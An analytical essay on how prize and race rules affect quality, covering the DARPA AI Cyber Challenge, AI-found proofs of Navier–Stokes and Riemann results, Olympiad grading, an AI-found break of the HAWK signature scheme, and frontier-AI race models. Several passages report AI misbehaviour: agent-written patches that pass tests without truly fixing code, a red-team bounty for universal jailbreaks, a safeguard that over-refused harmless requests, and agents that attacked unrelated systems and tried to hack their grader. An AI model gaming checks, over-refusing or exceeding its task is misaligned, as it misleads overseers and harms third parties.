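Software maintainers would probably want a heavier penalty for wrong repairs, since someone has to read each one. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, report that the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers.

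DARPA counted a repair as inaccurate if it failed to build, fixed none of the known flaws, or worked but duplicated another from the same team. A repair that broke one of the program's normal functions earned nothing but left the team's accuracy unchanged. DARPA reasoned that developers routinely submit a change, see it fail the project's tests and try again. The slightly odd result was that a repair that damaged the program could hurt a team's score less than a redundant one that worked.

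The contest penalised incorrect bundles more directly. A bundle stated that particular proofs, repairs or bug reports concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and an incorrect one could lose points. Teams could revise bundles freely until the deadline. On average, they submitted bundles about 36% of the way through the window, later than repairs. Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct, compared with only about half of the repairs.

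This fits the idea that people take more care when errors are penalized and waiting isn't, but it is weak evidence. Bundling is an easier task, because a system that builds a repair from a proof has already linked the two. Bundles also had to come late because they depended on earlier submissions. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed only because the repair inside them did not work.

### The system that kept running

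*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Carney, lists each team's points before the accuracy penalty was applied, and Zhang and colleagues counted the repairs. Dividing a team's repair points by its number of correct repairs shows how much it lost by being slow.

| Team | Correct repairs | Repair accuracy | Average points per correct repair (maximum 6) | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
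|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 31 of 37 | 84% | 5.5 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 19 of 24 | 79% | 5.3 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 20 of 63 | 32% | 5.5 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 14 of 60 | 23% | 5.5 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 11 of 11 | 100% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 3 of 4 | 75% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 3 | 33% | 5.4 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Speed hardly affected the ranking. Trail of Bits finished 173 points behind Team Atlanta, and matching Team Atlanta's repair speed would have gained it only about five points, including the effect on bundles. Team Atlanta won because it made many more correct repairs.

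Team Atlanta could do so largely because its system was still working. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Zhang and colleagues found no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase and none from Theori's after the fourth, although both had been competitive until then. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. The 42-b3yond-6ug system was second only to Team Atlanta's at proving flaws, but a bug in the part that submitted repairs left it with almost none. Team Atlanta's system was unavailable on one set of Java challenges, but it scored in all seven phases and built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped.

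Many of the flaws released later were fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something crashes. They concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Such a system would have had to handle 48 different challenges over six days with nobody to restart it, a much longer test of reliability than the Ansari X Prize's two flights.

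The teams also had a chance to find such faults beforehand. DARPA held three compulsory but unscored rounds in April, May and June 2025, and afterwards gave each team the data from its own system. According to Zhang and colleagues, these rounds used separate challenges that mirrored the scored ones. Some serious faults still remained, as they had at the Robotics Challenge. Teams lost access to their computers once the scored round opened, so nobody could repair a system that had stopped.

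Team Atlanta may also have led because it spent more. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that Team Atlanta spent $103,300 on computing and language models, against $39,600 for Trail of Bits and $31,800 for Theori. Part of the difference must come from the other systems stopping, because a system that isn't running spends little. But Team Atlanta also ran several methods side by side, which costs more and makes it less likely to miss a flaw.

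The explanation based on stability comes partly from the winners. Researchers from Georgia Tech, which led Team Atlanta, and Texas A&M University, which fielded Fuzzing Brain, helped write the study, as did staff at Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organise the contest. The scores come from the official database, and the study describes Team Atlanta's failures. Still, its judgement that Team Atlanta struck the best balance of research, engineering and strategy would be more convincing if it came from independent researchers.

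### Theori's expensive guesses

Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. The penalty cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between the second and third prizes.

Theori had knowingly taken risks. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the teams based on podcast interviews and written before the results, reports that Theori's system would submit repairs for flaws it had not proved, up to two for each repair backed by a proof. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted a repair without a proof. Team Atlanta turned off its system's ability to do so before the final to avoid the penalty.

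Theori's plan was not reckless, because DARPA's formula penalized a few wrong guesses only lightly. A system that submits a correct proof, repair and bundle along with two wrong guesses has an accuracy of 60% and loses only 2.6% of its points on that challenge. Theori lost 7.2% overall. Zhang and colleagues blame its aggressive strategy, but they also report that its wrong repairs, like Fuzzing Brain's, came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect that the systems were generating many repairs in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Much of the loss may therefore have come from a software fault rather than the risk Theori meant to take. Because DARPA calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, the bursts did not reduce Theori's score on the others. If DARPA had applied the formula once to Theori's whole score, using its overall accuracy of 44%, the loss would have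 been about 9.5%.

Guessing could still have been worthwhile. Theori needed only about three extra correct repairs to make up for the penalty.

Shellphish's system waited at least an hour before submitting repairs and tested each repaired program for five minutes with new inputs. All 11 of its repairs were correct. The delay lowered its score by roughly 0.6 points per repair, or about 10 points in total including bundles, which was too little to change its fifth place. It ranked low because it repaired so few flaws. Zhang and colleagues think its 53-component system was overcomplicated and less reliable as a result, and they attribute its perfect record partly to the particular flaws it repaired.

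In one case, a time limit set by the team itself prevented a repair. Team Atlanta gave its system 30 minutes per flaw so that it could handle dozens of challenges at once. Rebuilding Wireshark, a program of nearly five million lines, used up most of that time. One of the system's repair agents later fixed the flaw in a laboratory test without the limit.

The contest as a whole gives little sign that rewarding speed made the work worse, since speed and quality improved together between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, according to Carney, the systems repaired 25% of the planted flaws and took two hours on average. In the final, they repaired 68% in an average of 45 minutes. The scoring rules can't explain much of this improvement, because the teams also had another year, $2 million each to improve their systems, and better language models to build on.

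### Repairs that passed and were still wrong

These accuracy figures depend on how well the judges could recognise a correct repair. In the semifinal, a system could score for repairing a flaw only if it had first proved the flaw itself. In the final, a repair had to stop every crash that any of the seven teams or the organisers had found for the same flaw, and the program had to pass its functional tests. This rule meant that teams tested their rivals' repairs, and Trail of Bits says its system deliberately looked for proofs that might break them. DARPA also planned audits after the round and threatened to disqualify systems that hid a flaw without fixing it.

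These automatic checks are strong, but a program can stop crashing and pass its tests while still behaving wrongly. To find out how often that happens, Zhang and colleagues later gave the same 63 flaws to two simple AI agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, and a minimal agent designed for security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working proof of each flaw. The researchers first checked automatically whether each repaired program could be built, had stopped crashing and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then independently read every repair that passed.

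They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some treated only the symptom, for example by making a program give up after a fixed number of steps instead of correcting an infinite loop. Others changed what the program did, such as a repair to an image library that stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others fixed one route to a flaw and left another open, or introduced a new bug. These repairs passed the tests without correctly repairing the program, much as AI agents do when they cheat on tasks.

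These failures probably happened because the agents worked until they passed the checks, and the checks were incomplete. Time pressure can't explain them, because the two agents weren't competing and nothing in their test rewarded speed.

The results do not mean that 40% of the finalists' repairs were wrong, because the finalists' systems were more sophisticated. Several tested each repair against many crashing inputs or had a second AI model review it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the finalists mostly produced fewer wrong repairs than the two agents. But that comparison is rough, because the finalists' percentages come from the contest's scoring, which counted a duplicate as a mistake. The true share of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's repairs that worked is probably higher than 32% and 23%. For the other teams, some repairs that earned points may have had faults that the judges missed.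 Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests add checks on whether a repair preserves a program's intended behaviour.

Reviewing the repairs cost much more than producing them. The two agents used about $340 of language model time, while the reviews took one person two weeks, or about 45 minutes per repair. A sponsor that wanted people to review every entry would have to pay for that time or limit the number of entries.

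Later studies have found similar error rates. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that a team from the contest reviewed 630 AI-written repairs by hand and judged 20% to 40% of them wrong, although all the wrong ones had passed the automatic checks. He adds that the team got better results by collecting repairs from several systems and choosing the one most likely to be correct.

The most demanding test so far is *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which retested the systems of the contest's top three teams along with eight other agents. In each of its 213 tasks, the cause of the flaw lay outside the part of the program named in the crash report, so treating the symptom would not be enough. The researchers first checked only whether the original crash had stopped. They then added more crashing inputs and compared the program's behaviour on ordinary inputs with that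 of a correctly repaired copy. Checking only the original crash overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83 on average. The three agents that did best on this simple check passed it more than 97% of the time, but solved only about half the tasks under the full set of checks.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would expose shallow repairs, so the factor would probably be smaller for a typical mix of flaws. DARPA's checks were also stricter than a single crash test, because they used proofs from every team. But comparing the repaired program with a correct copy could detect changes in behaviour that DARPA's functional tests did not cover. The organisers of a contest with planted flaws already have the correct code, so they could add this check with fairly little effort.

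### What became of the systems

DARPA wanted the systems to be useful after the contest, and the rules required all seven finalists to release their code under an open-source licence, which they did. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered $1.4 million, or $200,000 per team, for integrating the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

The published code was hard to use. In March 2026, more than half a year after the final, Chin and colleagues examined all seven systems and described them as largely unusable by anyone except the teams that built them. The rules had required teams to run their systems on Microsoft's cloud service, in an environment the organisers set up and later shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and could not work on a new project without that environment. DARPA scored what the systems did during the final, and its formula gave no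 points for software that outsiders could run.

This judgement may have been a little harsh. Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had released standalone versions and that Shellphish had published instructions for running its system locally. Trail of Bits says its system runs on a laptop. At a conference in August 2026, Chin and colleagues applied the criticism only to "the majority" of the systems. They also had a stake in the criticism, since they had built a solution to the problem.

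Their solution, OSS-CRS, is a common framework that runs these systems on an ordinary machine, limits their spending and lets them share results. The researchers, several of whom had worked on Team Atlanta's system, moved that system to the framework and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. By April 2026, according to Diecks, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has since taken on the framework. Its podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), reports that the contest's systems have found real bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system.

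The foundation has people check the systems' reports and proposed repairs before they go to software maintainers, because so many repairs that pass the automatic checks turn out to be wrong.

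## How are results checked when AI developers race to solve open problems?

Mathematics has a much stricter automatic check than the ones that accepted so many wrong software repairs. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, software can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. This changed the race to solve famous problems in 2026, because an AI developer could find a proof in days and know it was correct before announcing it. Haste still did damage, mostly to the explanations and to the record of who had done what.

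### A prize that waits two years

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solver to publish in a refereed journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute looks for signs of this in articles, conferences and awards. If it finds them, it can appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the solution. It takes no direct submissions and gives no explanation to people whose work it rejects.

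The rules also don't guarantee the whole prize to whoever solves a problem first. The institute considers whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, and it can include that person in the award. If it can't settle who deserves the credit, it may pay nobody.

The institute has awarded the prize once, for the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in March 2010, but he turned it down. Other mathematicians spent much of the time in between working through the argument. One pair published explanatory notes in a journal and another pair wrote a book, according to *ミレニアム懸賞問題* on the Japanese site 科学なるほど新聞.

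### A proof in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in open space or in a repeating pattern. Under statements C and D, a flow can break down, and the solver may apply a smooth outside force to the fluid.

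OpenAI proved C and D. According to its own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems and shared useful findings between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it, and OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

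The prize money can't have been OpenAI's motive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and the company said it did not intend to claim the $1 million. It wanted to show how fast its models were improving. It could do that on the day of the announcement, so the Clay Institute's two-year wait was no reason for anyone to slow down.

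The Lean check worked as a quality floor and added only about a fifth to the time spent finding the proof, so OpenAI could be both first and correct. In the illustrative model of racing, by contrast, a floor more than tripled the time an entrant needed.

### The rivals who published early

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They had been using AI models from both companies to extend a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. The method builds a solution out of infinitely many layers, each adding finer and faster motion than the last. It had already produced blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with an irregular outside force, whereas the Clay problem requires a smooth one.

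In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge got a smooth force to work for the Euler equations. They had a Lean check by 22 August but did not publish, because the AI-written proof was close to unreadable and they wanted to rewrite it so other mathematicians could follow it. Then they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. They released three papers late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologised that one of them was "AI slop".

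The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, regretted that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been forced to publish before they had digested and polished their work. Tao regards solving such problems as only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures would also lead us to expect rushed work to suffer. But crystallographers who feared a rival produced less accurate structures, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's theorems were as correct as they would have been a month later. Lean's check protected the theorems' correctness but not the clarity of the work, because a minimum standard protects only the qualities it tests.

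The two sides disagree about how OpenAI reached its result. Buckmaster alleges that the company focused on the outside-force approach after hearing of his work, and that it wanted to leave Alpöge off a joint announcement because of his employer (Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports his account). OpenAI replies that it gave its agents all four versions of the problem, that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release, and that it offered to recognise that the pair reached the Euler result first.

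Buckmaster had also put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI also says that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, the August breakthrough could not have reached the model through training, though older work might have.

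Even if OpenAI's account is true, the rumour was useful, because knowing that a problem has just been solved is a good reason to spend several million dollars on it that week. The National Research Council's remedy for races is to pay the first team to achieve the goal, not the first to report it. That would help only a little here, because dated Lean files can show when each team had a finished proof but not where an idea came from. An outsider would need the prompts and the agents' messages to trace that. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts.

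Some of the credit belongs to people on neither side. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The Clay rule on earlier insights seems designed for such a case.

### Which theorem did the computer check?

Scientific American reported that a Lean check "all but guarantees" a proof's correctness. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. If someone wrote the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean but forgot to require that the external force be smooth, Lean would accept a proof of that statement, even though it would be much easier to prove than the one worth $1 million. Reviewers also have to check which assumptions a proof relies on, because Lean lets users add their own.

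This is far less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually short. Neutral experts can also do it before the race starts and publish the formal statement, so that competitors can't be accused afterwards of proving a more convenient one.

An accurate formal statement can still disappoint people if the original problem was loosely defined. Most experts think about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force because they assume the force doesn't affect whether the flow blows up. Scientific American therefore predicted that some mathematicians would call OpenAI's proof a loophole. But the official problem description allows the force, and OpenAI's proof met its terms.

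Mathematicians did not have to argue about the loophole for long. On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's widely reported result, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger theorem, a proof of blowup with no outside force. They again used AI heavily and checked the proof in Lean. The new proof refutes statement A directly, which OpenAI's result did not. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a proof for the Euler equations without a force, this time in a form that people could read.

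### Seventeen million lines

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If it is true, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read all the Lean. The day after the announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared both the statement and the proof correct. They had "full confidence" in it, according to Faisal (2026) in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's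 Riemann Hypothesis Proof*.

Almost nobody could yet explain why the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed the three results of 20 November by how well people understood them, and put this one last. He expected that extracting the proof's strategy would take some time, and thought it helped that there was a human author to ask.

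The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its problems. The institute won't pay the prize yet. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports the institute's position that a formal check alone does not satisfy the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance.

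The written rules, which date from 2018, require publication, two years of rigorous examination, and acceptance, but they don't mention understanding. They didn't need to in 2018, because mathematicians could hardly come to accept a proof without some of them understanding it. With Lean, they can accept a proof that none of them understands. The institute's position is now rather like that of the Commissioners of Longitude when they asked whether anyone else could make Harrison's watch. But the institute had reserved the power to decide what counts as acceptance, so Alpöge can't say, as Harrison did, that the sponsor changed the deal.

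The condition gives somebody a reason to write the explanation, which no other reward in this race does. One could reasonably object that if the prize exists to reward whoever establishes the truth, withholding the money after the truth is established punishes the solver for the length of the proof. The rules allow the institute to relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that it is likely to be correct, but they contain no similar exception for the two-year wait.

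### Two gold medals, two sets of graders

The previous year's race involved much easier problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems over two days. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limits, writing their proofs in ordinary language, and scored 35 out of 42 points.

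OpenAI chose three former Olympiad medallists to grade its model's proofs. They marked each proof independently and agreed on the scores, and the company published the proofs. Google DeepMind arranged with the organisers for their coordinators to mark its model's work by the same standards as the students'. The company's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score.

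The difference mattered because OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind pointed out that one lost point would have turned the gold into a silver, and that only the organisers had the official marking scheme. Former medallists can recognise a correct proof, but whether a small gap loses a point is a matter of convention, and graders picked by the company are badly placed to decide it.

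OpenAI announced its Olympiad result on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. People involved in the marking said the organisers had asked AI companies to wait a week so that the students could enjoy their success. OpenAI had no formal arrangement with the Olympiad, and said the one organiser it spoke to had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over. The embargo therefore disadvantaged most the company that had submitted to official marking. A sponsor who wants to stop a race to announce needs terms that bind everyone, including those who never sign up.

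Through official marking, the organisers could vouch only for the proofs. They said they could not verify how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

### Two years of attack, then 60 hours

Some results, such as the security of a digital signature scheme, cannot be checked conclusively. A digital signature lets a computer confirm that a message or software update came from its claimed sender. Future quantum computers could forge the signatures in common use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been running a public competition for replacements. Designers submit their schemes by a common deadline, and cryptographers then spend years trying to break them. Nobody can prove outright that a practical scheme is secure, so the evidence for its security is that many capable people have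 tried to break it and failed.

The deadline removes any reward for finishing early. Rivals do much of the checking, because an entrant who breaks a competing scheme builds a reputation and eliminates a competitor. Similarly, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge benefited from finding inputs that defeated each other's repairs.

Long scrutiny has repeatedly exposed flaws. Rainbow, a signature scheme in an earlier NIST competition, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens described an attack on it in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). That summer another candidate, SIKE, was broken by an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core, less than a month after NIST had advanced it to a further round.

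HAWK, a candidate in the current competition, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours of model work and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users had to replace it.

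The competition worked, but the episode also weakens the evidence for every scheme that has only survived review for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in five has a fatal flaw and that reviewers find half of the remaining flaws each year. After two years, about 6% of the surviving candidates are still flawed, and after four years 1.5%. If AI models let reviewers find half of the remaining flaws every three months, six months of review would remove as many flaws as two years did before. But better attackers may also find flaws that the old reviewers would never have found, so the years a scheme survived before such models existed are weaker evidence than they seem.

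### How much haste could each check tolerate?

Haste posed little risk to correctness in the Navier–Stokes race because the check was conclusive and finished before the announcement. Had Lean found a gap, OpenAI would have had nothing to announce. The race instead disadvantaged readers, who got proofs that their authors had not had time to explain, and Buckmaster and Alpöge, who lost control of when to publish. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case of the same thing, though nobody has suggested that a rival forced Alpöge to publish.

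A few days without an official Olympiad score were tolerable. The proofs were short and public, so any mathematician who doubted a score could read them, and an error would have embarrassed a company without hurting anyone who relied on the result. Waiting a week would have allowed time for official marking, and OpenAI would have lost some attention without any loss to the public.

NIST's digital signature competition could tolerate almost no undetected flaws. If a flaw is found before NIST makes its choice, the designers lose a few years' work. If it is found afterwards, manufacturers have to replace the scheme in every device that uses it, and until they finish, an attacker can pass off malicious software as genuine. No amount of computing at the end of a race can substitute for giving attackers time to try to break a scheme, although stronger attackers may need less time.

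## Which prize rules could work for frontier AI developers?

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already compete for a reward much larger than any prize. A company whose model is ahead attracts customers, investors and staff, and it doesn't first have to show a judge that the model is safe. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and mentions that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. If being first were worth a tenth of one percent of that market, the reward would be $30 billion, or 300 times the purse of XPRIZE Carbon Removal.

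The market is less harsh than a strict race rule in one respect, because companies in second or third place also sell their models. Companies also lose customers over some kinds of poor quality. For example, a customer whose programming assistant writes broken code will soon try another one. But customers have much less reason to care whether the same model could help someone else attack a power station.

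Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can also compete on safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company. He also concedes that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. But in July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

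### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams.

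Suppose no team knows how capable it is. Cutting safety by a little raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, the team wins one time in n anyway, and the cut makes its own disaster more likely in those cases. The two effects balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

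| Teams | Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Their own capability, or everyone's | 67% |

The last row is surprising. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its own precautions to stay in front. Public rankings of AI models give companies this kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

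In that model, everyone loses equally from a disaster, and each team moves only once. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead lets developers watch each other over time and copy the strategies that do better. Safe developers pay a cost and advance at speed 1, while unsafe developers pay nothing and advance faster. The first to reach the goal wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner loses everything with some probability.

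If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Above about 78%, developers choose safety on their own. Below 33%, unsafe work is better even for the group, because the gain in speed outweighs the occasional loss. Between those levels, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe developers beat safe ones and the others copy them.

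Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slowed the developer that made it. In the middle zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe work more than rewards did, even when it was inefficient. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the receiver a lot. Developers who gave rewards also stayed rare, since they did better by being safe and letting others hand out the rewards. But strong punishment, unlike rewards, also suppressed harmless fast work in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and sanctions when it is clearly high.

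The model's rewards are favours between competitors, so the result applies to cash prizes only by analogy. The model also leaves out harm to other people, because an unsafe developer loses only its own winnings. If a disaster also costs outsiders nine times what the prize is worth, haste is good for society only when the risk is below about one in thirty, rather than one in three.

### Slowing down together

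In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) tried to find a way out of that middle zone by agreement. It gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments eventually coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, as the second needed its rivals' agreement.

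The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in favour the same day, 12 September. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued those three companies and Anthropic in a federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that rivals harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

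Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

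Antitrust specialists were calmer but mostly reached the same conclusion about the exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who replied opposed a special exemption, and many wanted the agencies to publish guidance or rule quickly on specific plans. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure and lost. The replies were few and anonymous. Miller, a practising lawyer and author of *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

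Companies probably have room to agree on how to test a model, but an agreement on how fast to build one would be much harder to defend. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

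This legal difficulty is one point in favour of prizes, because each company can accept a sponsor's terms separately, with no agreement between rivals. That would work less well if the sponsor were a trade body that the rivals controlled.

### A quality floor fixed in advance

A prize could require a minimum level of safety to win, but it is hard to decide what to measure. The L Prize judges could cover most of what mattered about a lamp by testing its brightness and lifetime. Nobody has an equivalent list of tests for an AI model that writes software, answers medical questions and runs for days unattended, so a sponsor has to pick one narrow danger and set a minimum safety level for that.

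Even a narrow floor needs a limit on how often the model refuses reasonable requests, because a model that refuses everything will pass any test that counts only dangerous answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who could find a single method of getting a version of Claude to answer every question in a forbidden set. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. The system did very well by that measure, but it also refused many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

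A second problem is who has to meet the floor. Often one company develops a general model and another adapts it, for example into a tool for hospitals. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows mathematically that a badly designed floor can lower overall safety, because the developer relies on the adapter to meet it. As an invented example, suppose the developer would spend 6 on safety and the adapter 2. If a rule makes the adapter spend 4, the developer might cut its own spending to 3, and the total falls from 8 to 7. The paper is about regulation, but a prize for safe finished products could have the same effect. The obvious fix is to set a floor for the developer too.

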